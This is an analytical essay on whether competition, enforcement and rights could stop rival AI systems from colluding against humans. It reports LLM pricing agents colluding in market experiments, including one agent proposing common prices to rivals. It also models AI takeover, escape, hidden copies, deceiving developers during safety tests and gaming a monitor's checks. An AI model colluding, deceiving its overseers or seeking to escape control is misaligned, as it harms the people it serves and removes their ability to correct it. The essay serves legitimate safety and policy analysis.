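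Much of the disagreement is about *t*, since rivals who can't trust each other have little reason to share a risk. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways AI systems might raise *t*. They might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or oversee the construction of another AI that they trust to represent their joint interests.

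In the coalition model, the weaker system has reason to fear its stronger partner. That problem would disappear once both systems had handed their resources to a successor they built together. The handover itself would be risky, because the system that gave up its resources first would be vulnerable to the other. They could reduce this risk by transferring a little at a time, so that neither could gain much by stopping partway.

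Humans couldn't join such a deal if they couldn't tell a trustworthy successor from a fraudulent one. A system that robbed humans also wouldn't necessarily damage its reputation with other AI systems. The supplement points out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. This is again the peace in which AI systems respect only each other's property.

AI systems might leave humans out of their deals even if they couldn't read each other's minds. Powerful parties often negotiate with each other more than with the weak, as Britain and France did when they settled Siam's position in an agreement Siam didn't sign. Suppose humans offer one AI system a reward for exposing another. The two systems could exchange thousands of messages before the humans met again to discuss the offer, which would give the threatened system plenty of time to make a better offer.

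Giving the systems opposed goals would rule out such bargains only if every gain for one were a loss for the other, as when one wants as much of something as possible and the other wants as little as possible. Most differences in goals are not like this. A system that wants computers and one that wants factories could both gain by seizing resources and dividing them. Training a critic to attack another system's answers sets the two against each other over the critic's score, but they might still agree about something they both value more.

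A system plotting against humans would also have to find partners. If it couldn't tell which other systems were loyal to humans, the first one it approached might expose it, much as a general risks arrest when he sounds out other officers about a coup. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that misaligned systems would look for a way around such problems, but they don't show that every group of capable systems would find one.

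Drexler's answer depends on his view that people can get superhuman plans and criticism from systems that do limited tasks and have no lasting goals beyond them. If he is right, the systems that help to build defences need not resemble the sociopaths. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems smart enough for the most important work would also be smart enough to plot. Nobody has yet built systems capable enough to settle the disagreement.

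### Programs that read each other

Game theory gives one exact account of how two rivals could trust each other without an enforcer. Suppose two AI systems have a single chance to plot against their users. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the plot secret or reveal it.

| System A | System B | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | 3 | 3 |
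| Keeps quiet | Betrays | 0 | 5 |
| Betrays | Keeps quiet | 5 | 0 |
| Betrays | Betrays | 1 | 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by betraying the plot and only 3 by keeping quiet. If B betrays the plot, A gets 1 by betraying it too and nothing by keeping quiet. A therefore does better by betraying the plot whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both betray it, each gets 1, and their users learn of the plot.

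Now suppose each system must leave the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A submits a program that keeps quiet if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays the plot. If B submits the same program, both keep quiet and each system gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program betrays the plot and B gets at most 1. Neither system can gain by changing its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

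The systems in this example interact only once, and no court can enforce an agreement between them. Their programs enforce it instead, because each is committed in advance to punishing betrayal. Limiting each AI system to one decision may therefore protect humans less than the theory of cartels suggests. Drexler's limits on communication would still help, since the programs can't respond to code they can't read.

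Requiring identical code makes the arrangement fragile, because a single extra space would ruin it. A program that tolerates such differences could keep quiet 5 percent of the time without checking the other program. The rest of the time, it would simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs keeps quiet without checking, which takes an average of twenty steps. Each program in the chain then copies that choice, so both keep quiet. A program that always betrays would get 5 from this one in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the others, for an average of 1.2, below the 3 it could have had by keeping quiet.

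However, two programs that always betray the plot are also in equilibrium, because neither system could do better by changing only its own program. The theory shows only that rivals who can read each other's code could collude. They would still need to settle on compatible programs.

### Opaque networks and hidden copies

Today's AI systems are harder to read than the programs in this example. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developers set through training, not on rules that somebody wrote. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that even the most advanced methods can't fully explain how such a model turns its input into an answer. One AI system could test another by running it in many situations, but the other might behave differently when the stakes were real.

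An inspection doesn't have to be perfect to make collusion possible. Suppose honest conspirators always pass it, while a traitor passes with probability *m*. If the traitor fails, both systems betray the plot and get 1. A traitor therefore expects

5*m* + 1(1 − *m*) = 1 + 4*m*,

which is less than the 3 it could get by keeping quiet if *m* is below 0.5. The inspection has to catch only half of all traitors. But if successful treachery were worth 41 instead of 5, perhaps because the traitor could then rule alone, *m* would have to be below 0.05. The kind of collusion that humans have most reason to fear would need much better inspections than an agreement to fix prices.

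AI systems can also exist in many copies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that people can very easily copy or slightly alter an agent so that the new version escapes a penalty meant for the old one. AI conspirators would have the same trouble penalizing each other. A system might pass an inspection and keep its promise while another copy running elsewhere broke that promise.

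Finally, a system has to verify that the code it inspects is the code that will run. It might have to rely on secure hardware, or on whoever operates the data centre. If humans operate it, the colluding systems would need confirmation from the people they are plotting against. Brin's proposal to tie each AI system to a registered piece of hardware could make verification easier, because it would also help conspirators confirm which system they are dealing with.

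Better inspection methods might also help humans. If developers could reliably read a model's goals, they could avoid using misaligned models and would depend less on rivalry to control them. The danger would come mainly from methods that only AI systems could use.

Two copies of the same model may need inspections less, since each has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does.

### Agents that set prices

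Most experiments on current models test something simpler than program equilibrium. Researchers put AI agents in a market, give them no way to make promises, and see whether they compete.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each product cost 1 to make. In theory, competing firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision. It could not send messages, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude.

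The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Agents charged an average of 1.69 in the last fifty rounds when their instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. They charged significantly more when the instructions stressed profit instead, and the two firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

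High prices alone don't prove that the agents feared retaliation, so Fish and her colleagues tested for that fear. They returned to early rounds of the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by 0.039 on average, or about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cut with a cut of their own, as members of a cartel might. But only 221 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans expressed a wish to avoid a price war.

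One result fits poorly with the idea that the agents were calculating like a cartel. Fish and colleagues told some of them that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Firms that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The researchers speculate that telling the agents to value the future less made them think about it more.

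These agents colluded in the sense economists usually apply to algorithms: they reached prices above the competitive level without anybody designing them to. They may have learned some of this by imitation, since the texts used to train language models include much business advice and writing about cartels. The researchers consider it plausible that such texts, including their own paper, influence how models set prices. The agents were also not disobeying anyone, since their users had asked for profit and nobody had forbidden high prices.

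A user might not get a useful warning by asking an AI system about collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, it said no.

Agents that can talk to each other may go further. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a test called Vending-Bench. The model later noted, "my pricing coordination worked". This is closer to an ordinary cartel, because one agent made an explicit proposal to the others. But it is a single report about a test in which the agent's job was to make money, so it is weak evidence of what such a model would do if more than money were at stake.

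### Do numbers and variety help?

Keppo and his colleagues tested conditions much like Drexler's in a similar pricing game. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The table compares the resulting prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

| Sellers | Price above 1.47 |
|---|---:|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
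| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A language model and a simple learning program | 2–8% |

Several of the results support Drexler. Prices were lower when one agent couldn't see what the other had charged, and five agents never settled on a stable price. But adding a third seller raised prices, so one more rival isn't always an improvement.

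The result for five sellers was also probably worse for customers than it looks. Competition among five sellers should push the price below 1.47, so a price 3 percent above 1.47 may still be well above the competitive level. The demand formula used by Fish and colleagues gives a competitive price of 1.47 for two sellers, but about 1.31 for five. If it also applies here, the five agents charged about 15 percent more than the competitive price. Even that may be an underestimate, because when agents failed to settle on a price, Keppo and colleagues used the lowest price any of them charged in the final round.

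Only some kinds of variety prevented collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a simple program that learns by trial and error did prevent stable collusion. The program didn't respond to its competitor's attempts to keep prices steady. Such a pairing may be of limited use for Drexler's purposes, since a program too simple to recognise an offer to collude is probably also too simple to find a hidden fault in an advanced design.

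The short-sighted agent was following instructions to maximise immediate profit, so its behaviour is better described as obedience to a prompt than as a failure of trust. This could help designers, since they write the instructions. It would help less with a misaligned AI that had its own goals and only pretended to follow its instructions.

### Prohibitions and fines

Firms can also collude by dividing a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents learned to do this without being able to talk to each other. In one version of its game, two firms sell two products, and each firm can make one of them for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Each product's price starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 for every unit of it the firms sell.

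If the firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 a round and customers pay about 63 a unit. If each makes only the product it makes more cheaply and chooses the most profitable quantity, it earns 1,800 and customers pay 70. Each firm therefore gains about 356 a round when they divide the products between them.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this kind of market to compare a written prohibition with punishment. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program watched the firms' output and could warn, fine or suspend them. The researchers scored each run by how far the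 firms' output departed from what competition would produce.

| Rules for the agents | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written prohibition made little difference overall. In runs with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score even rose, from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale that ends at 4. But in their pricing game, Keppo and colleagues found that the same model did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

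Pairing models from different companies did not help. Without rules, these pairs scored about 3.2 on average, compared with 3.0 for pairs of identical models.

The fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record. Suppose a firm that divides the market and earns 1,800 has an even chance of a fine each round. A fine of 35 percent then costs it 315 on average, which is less than the 356 it gains from collusion. A fine of 75 percent costs it 675, so collusion no longer pays. The monitoring program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs, but suspended firms only 12 times. Other researchers have found that much simpler pricing programs also colluded less as the penalty for high prices increased, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*.

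The agents may have been responding to more than the fines. Each round, they also received a notice about their standing, the penalties they faced and how to recover, while agents with the written prohibition got the same text every time. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from agents obeying more specific and more frequent instructions. Testing the same notices without fines would help separate the two explanations.

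The scores may also exaggerate the benefit to customers. They measure how the firms divide production, and the monitoring program looked for much the same signs, so an agent could improve its score by learning to pass the monitor's checks. A divided market also doesn't always mean high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that agents in the 2024 study often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did that, customers would pay 57.5, less than the 63 they would pay under ordinary competition.

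Still, the large difference between the effects of the prohibition and the fines suggests that AI agents, like the road builders in Ticino, may take a rule more seriously once somebody can punish them for breaking it. The researchers built the monitoring program into the market, so no agent could refuse to pay a fine, bribe the monitor or switch it off. Severe collusion still developed in half of the runs without rules, where the agents had no such authority above them and no way to enforce a deal with each other.

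## Who could stand above rival AI systems

The monitoring program that fined AI agents could rely on the researchers who had built its market to enforce the fines. Outside an experiment, an enforcer needs its own means of enforcing penalties on rivals, which human states still have. If AI systems became more powerful than those states, enforcement might fall to a legal system that humans and AI systems share, or to one AI system stronger than the rest. States might also try to prevent AI systems from becoming that powerful by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

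### What an enforcer needs

Suppose an AI system can gain *G* by defecting. The enforcer notices the defection with probability *p* and, having noticed it, manages to carry out the punishment with probability *q*. The punishment costs the system *L*. Defection then costs *pqL* on average, so a system that weighs only these amounts obeys if

*pqL* > *G*.

If *p* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *G* is 20, this becomes 50*q* > 20, so *q* must be above 0.4.

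Rivals who inform on each other raise *p*. If the enforcer noticed only a quarter of all defections, *q* would have to be above 0.8. If it noticed 15 percent, the expected penalty would be only 15 even if every defection it noticed were punished, and the system would defect. Informers can therefore make up for a fairly weak enforcer, but they don't help if *q* is zero.

*L* is how much worse off the system is after its punishment than it would have been if it had obeyed. *L* can be very small. In the law-journal article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that companies already have strong reasons to shut down or retrain any AI system whose goals differ from theirs. A misaligned AI that expects this anyway loses nothing more by being shut down for breaking a rule, so it is hard to deter, like a prisoner who already faces execution.

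The condition also assumes that the enforcer survives the defection. A car thief leaves the police force intact, but an AI system that seized the data centres and the weapons might not. Let *s* be the chance that such a takeover succeeds. If it succeeds, the system gets *G* and nobody is left to punish it. If it fails, the enforcer notices and punishes it with the same probabilities as before. The system holds back if

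(1 − *s*)*pqL* > *sG*.

The table assumes that the enforcer notices and punishes every failed takeover, and that the system then loses everything it has, which is worth 100.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Prize below which the threat deters it |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 11 |

A harsher punishment can't solve this problem, because the system has nothing more to lose. If it would gain 1,000 from a takeover, the threat of punishment deters it only while the chance of success is below about 9 percent. A sovereign deters rebellion mainly by keeping that chance very low.

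### Human states

States now direct their penalties at the companies that develop AI. The European Union has the broadest powers. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (which can do many different tasks), restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For uses that the AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

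Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, until December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, so detection does not depend on officials alone.

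The Commission has begun using its powers to request information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than thirty companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These inquiries raise *p*, but a company may still doubt that the Commission would impose its largest fines.

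American penalties are smaller. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. Later that month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation would cost about $91 million a year.

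Even the European fines might not deter a large company. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion, so a fine of 3 percent is €1.2 billion. If the Commission notices half of all violations and collects the full fine for 80 percent of those, a violation costs the company €480 million on average. A company that could earn an extra €1 billion by skipping a safety duty and releasing its model early would still profit on average. The Commission's power to restrict access to a model may be the stronger threat, because a developer could lose its sales across Europe.

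Punishing a company is also different from punishing an AI system. If a misaligned AI system deceives its developer during safety tests and the Commission fines the developer, the shareholders lose the money. The AI system loses nothing unless the developer then retrains it or switches it off. In effect, the state enforces rules on the developer, which must then enforce them on the AI system. A fine gives the developer a reason to look harder for deception, but not the ability to find deception that its best tests would miss.

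A state that controls computing hardware can act against the AI system itself, because a system can copy its code but not the chips it runs on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium and argues that states should know reliably where the chips are. It suggests monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location-reporting features to the chips. Officials would also check that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use. The paper's aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records could help a government find the data centres where a misaligned AI might be running and cut off their power.

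Such a switch would not have to work every time. Salib and Goldstein note that even an imperfect one could make attacking humans less attractive. In the earlier example, where the enforcer noticed half of all defections, a switch that worked half the time would be enough, since *q* had to be above only 0.4. The switch would also make a takeover less likely to succeed. But the threat of being switched off won't deter a system that expects humans to do it anyway, so the state has to leave obedient systems running, including some whose goals it dislikes.

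While states control the hardware, rival AI systems can be useful informants. They might notice hidden copies of another system or find flaws in its code that no human inspector would see. Better AI could weaken this control, however. If a system needed fewer chips, it could run on unregistered hardware. It might also pay or deceive the people who keep the inventory. And if governments put AI systems in charge of the data centres and the records, they would depend on one AI system to obey an order to switch off another.

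### Would AI systems respect human property?

Robin Hanson, an American economist, compares choosing what kind of AI systems to build with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the country's inhabitants to obey laws that protect his property. They don't need to share all his values. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on what they owned if AI systems much more capable than humans kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

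AI systems might respect only each other's property, Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The human inhabitants are supposed to follow the mice's choices, which they read from how the mice move across a board. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when the arrangement would end, but they expect the humans to end up with nearly all the power.

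Hanson's comparison is stronger than the story of the mice in one respect. A country that robs foreign retirees may frighten its own citizens, who might fear for their own property, and may hurt people who do business with the retirees. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant could not get it back once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Similarly, AI systems that had lent money to humans or signed long contracts with them would lose something if another system robbed those humans.

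But the Inquisition went on taking merchants' property. The lenders' losses gave them a reason to object but no power to stop it. And if the rule against theft protected every AI system and no humans, an AI system could be fairly sure that its own property would not be taken next, since AI systems and humans would usually be easy to tell apart. For Hanson's hope to come true, AI systems would need a reason to include humans in their law and a way to punish systems that ignored it.

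### Rights that give AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein try to supply that reason through trade. They first model current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property and has no rights. In the model, humans can leave AI systems alone or attack them, which includes shutting them down or retraining them. AI systems can leave humans alone or try to disempower them permanently.

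| AI systems | Humans | AI systems get | Humans get |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Leave alone | 5,000 | 0 |
| Leave alone | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between two conspirators, except that here cooperation would be good for humans. Salib and Goldstein choose the numbers for illustration. They assume that an attacker can seize what the other side would have used, that fighting destroys part of it, and that attacking is better than defending.

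A law might protect AI systems from deletion while still letting humans make them work. In the model, humans would then get 3,500 and obedient AI systems 1,500. Neither side would have a reason to change this, because the systems would get only 1,000 from a war if they rebelled, and humans would get only 3,000 if they stopped exploiting the systems and left them alone.

This peace is fragile, though. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so that humans and obedient AI systems have only 3,999 to divide. The systems need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems over leaving them alone, so no division gives both sides enough. AI systems might also doubt that humans would keep the promise, since humans would have to give something up each time they treated the systems better.

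Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed trade. If one side takes the goods without paying, or the money without delivering, a court makes it pay compensation, which reduces its payoff to 2. Both sides therefore prefer to keep the bargain.

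A trade brings each side only 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000, but an attack ends all trade, whereas peaceful parties can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But if each trade is worth δ times the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a lower δ, no number of trades would be enough.

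Frequent trade makes this condition easier to meet. A system that traded once a day would prefer peace if it valued a reward a year away at more than about 80 percent of the same reward today. If it traded once a week, the figure would have to be above about 97 percent. Humans and AI systems might make billions of bargains, so the condition isn't absurd, but a system that cares mostly about the near future wouldn't meet it.

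Trade also depends on trust, because each side will attack if it is sure the other is about to, even when trade is worth more than an attack. If peaceful trade would be worth 10,000 in total to an AI system, and *t* is the chance that humans will keep the peace, then trading brings the system 10,000*t* on average, while attacking brings 5,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*). The system trades if *t* is above 1/6. If trade were worth only 6,000, *t* would have to be above 1/2. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to demand them, because a voluntary concession would be better evidence of humans' intentions.

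#### Who enforces the contracts?

Ordinary courts, backed by police, would enforce these contracts. But they couldn't enforce a promise by humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be able to sue. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise to spare the institutions that enforce contracts. Their arrangement therefore has a sovereign for small disputes, but its survival depends on both sides valuing trade more than victory.

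Rights would also make smaller punishments possible. An AI system that owned money could pay a fine, and one that wanted to keep trading would have reason to avoid a ban. *L* would no longer be close to zero. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights. AI systems could be banned from buying weapons or political influence and from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain uncontrollable power, because waiting until it had done harm might be too late.

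A court like this could make good use of rivalry. Competing AI systems could offer people better terms, expose each other's breaches and testify about evidence too technical for a judge. A system that earned a steady income from humans would also have a reason to oppose an attack on them, since it would lose its customers. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it includes neither this incentive nor the possibility that one system could offer the others a share of what humans own, worth more to them than future trade with humans.

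#### How long would trade keep the peace?

Comparative advantage might keep AI systems hiring people even after AI became better at every job, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this depends on what limits the AI systems' work. If they were short of chips, they could hire people, who don't need chips, to maintain their servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But if they were short of energy, every person they kept alive would use some of it, so a more efficient AI system would do the work itself and might seize the world's power supply.

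The damage a war would do matters too. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over. If the AI systems had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent and humans only 8. Both sides could still do better by dividing the resources peacefully, but humans could get at most 28 percent. If AI systems were almost certain to win a war and it would do no damage, humans would have almost nothing to bargain with.

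One way to keep war harmful to AI systems would be to threaten what they value most. Salib and Goldstein mention a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. People could live without those chips more easily than AI systems could. But the device would have to survive sabotage by the systems it was meant to deter, and an accident could do great damage in peacetime.

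The evidence that trade prevents violence is encouraging but comes from conflicts among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite research showing that Hindus and Muslims have fought less in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. Those cities had governments above both communities, and neither community could do without people. The findings are therefore weak evidence about how a trading partner would behave if it might be able to replace its customers with machines.

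The rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, because a system that can own property can become rich enough to buy more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system strong enough to threaten humans would attack anyway if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. This follows from their first table, in which war is the only stable outcome. But if humans could have kept the system under control without granting it rights, they would have given up some of that control unnecessarily. Salib and Goldstein think systems weak enough to control would gain too little from rights to become a threat, but they admit it will probably be hard to tell when a dangerous one is about to arrive.

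### A dominant AI system

An AI system much stronger than all the others could enforce any rule it chose. It could watch its rivals closely and cut off the computing power of any that defected. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single system could plausibly reach this position through an early breakthrough, and they also suggest that several systems might merge.

If a dominant AI system cared about humans, it would solve the problem of punishing the rest. The others could inform on each other, and the dominant system, being stronger than all of them, would act on the information. But if the dominant system itself mistreated humans, they would have no enforcer to turn to. Rivalry among the others would therefore protect humans only if the dominant system wanted them protected.

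Competition could still help before anyone gave a system this much power, because developers could have rival systems criticise each candidate, much as Drexler proposes. But people might still choose wrongly, and they would not be able to reverse the choice afterwards.

Even a small chance of error may be too much for an irreversible decision. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the scientists went ahead because they calculated that the real risk was lower. If developers were 90 percent sure that a dominant AI system would treat humans well, the remaining 10 percent risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept such odds because they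 think losing to a rival would be worse.

Limiting an enforcer's power can protect other AI systems without protecting humans. Suppose the enforcer has a power of 8 and two other AI systems have 5 each. It can punish either of them, but the two could defeat it together, so it has reason to treat them fairly. If humans have a power of only 0.5, the enforcer could rob them without losing the support of the other two systems, unless those systems had their own reason to object.

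To stay dominant, a system would also have to stop its rivals and human engineers from building anything stronger. Even a benevolent system would therefore have reason to restrict what people could build. As AI capability grew, the system would either keep control of each new generation or hand over to a successor whose goals it had verified. Humans might not understand the successor well enough to check that judgement.

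### States that sabotage each other's AI projects

A government could try to stop another from building such a system. Hendrycks, who directs a safety research organisation, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to disable any project that threatens to give one country permanent dominance or produce an AI system that nobody can control. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

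A state worried about a rival's project would start with espionage. It might then secretly sabotage the project by getting an insider to tamper with the training data or by making the chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. A missile strike on the data centre would come later, followed by threats against other targets. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could interfere during construction.

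This arrangement is anarchic, like the balance between Britain and France in Siam. Each state enforces the limit because it fears what would happen if another crossed it. Rivalry contributes more here than in the other arrangements, because the rivals both detect and punish violations. But the rivals are governments, and the threat is meant to restrain the people who decide whether to build an AI system.

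Sabotage has to be very likely to succeed if the prize is large. Say a project costs a state 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and rivals can disable it with probability *m*. The state expects to gain by starting if

100(1 − *m*) > 20, so *m* < 0.8.

Rivals must therefore be able to stop more than 80 percent of such projects to discourage it. If the prize is 1,000, they must stop more than 98 percent. The prize would presumably grow as AI systems came closer to giving one country lasting dominance.

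Covert sabotage may also fail to deter. Training an AI model is unpredictable, so the victim might blame a software fault, which makes retaliation less likely but gives the victim no reason to fear further sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each state's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and they recommend that governments agree beforehand on what each step of escalation means. They also recommend building data centres far from cities. Even so, a nuclear power might retaliate with greater force if a missile destroyed one of its data centres.

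States also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. Each government might send its own inspector, so one could catch what another missed. But if the inspectors were misaligned, they would have a good opportunity to collude, because the governments would be relying on them for information that no human could check.

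Faster progress would leave less time to find a project and stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a government that inspected every six months could miss five years' worth of work.

Bombing the data centre that produced a misaligned AI would achieve little once the AI had escaped into computers around the world. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that humans might never regain control after a single escape, so sabotage has to work beforehand. The threat of sabotage would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a government might not see any single step as an attempt at dominance and might be taking the same steps itself.
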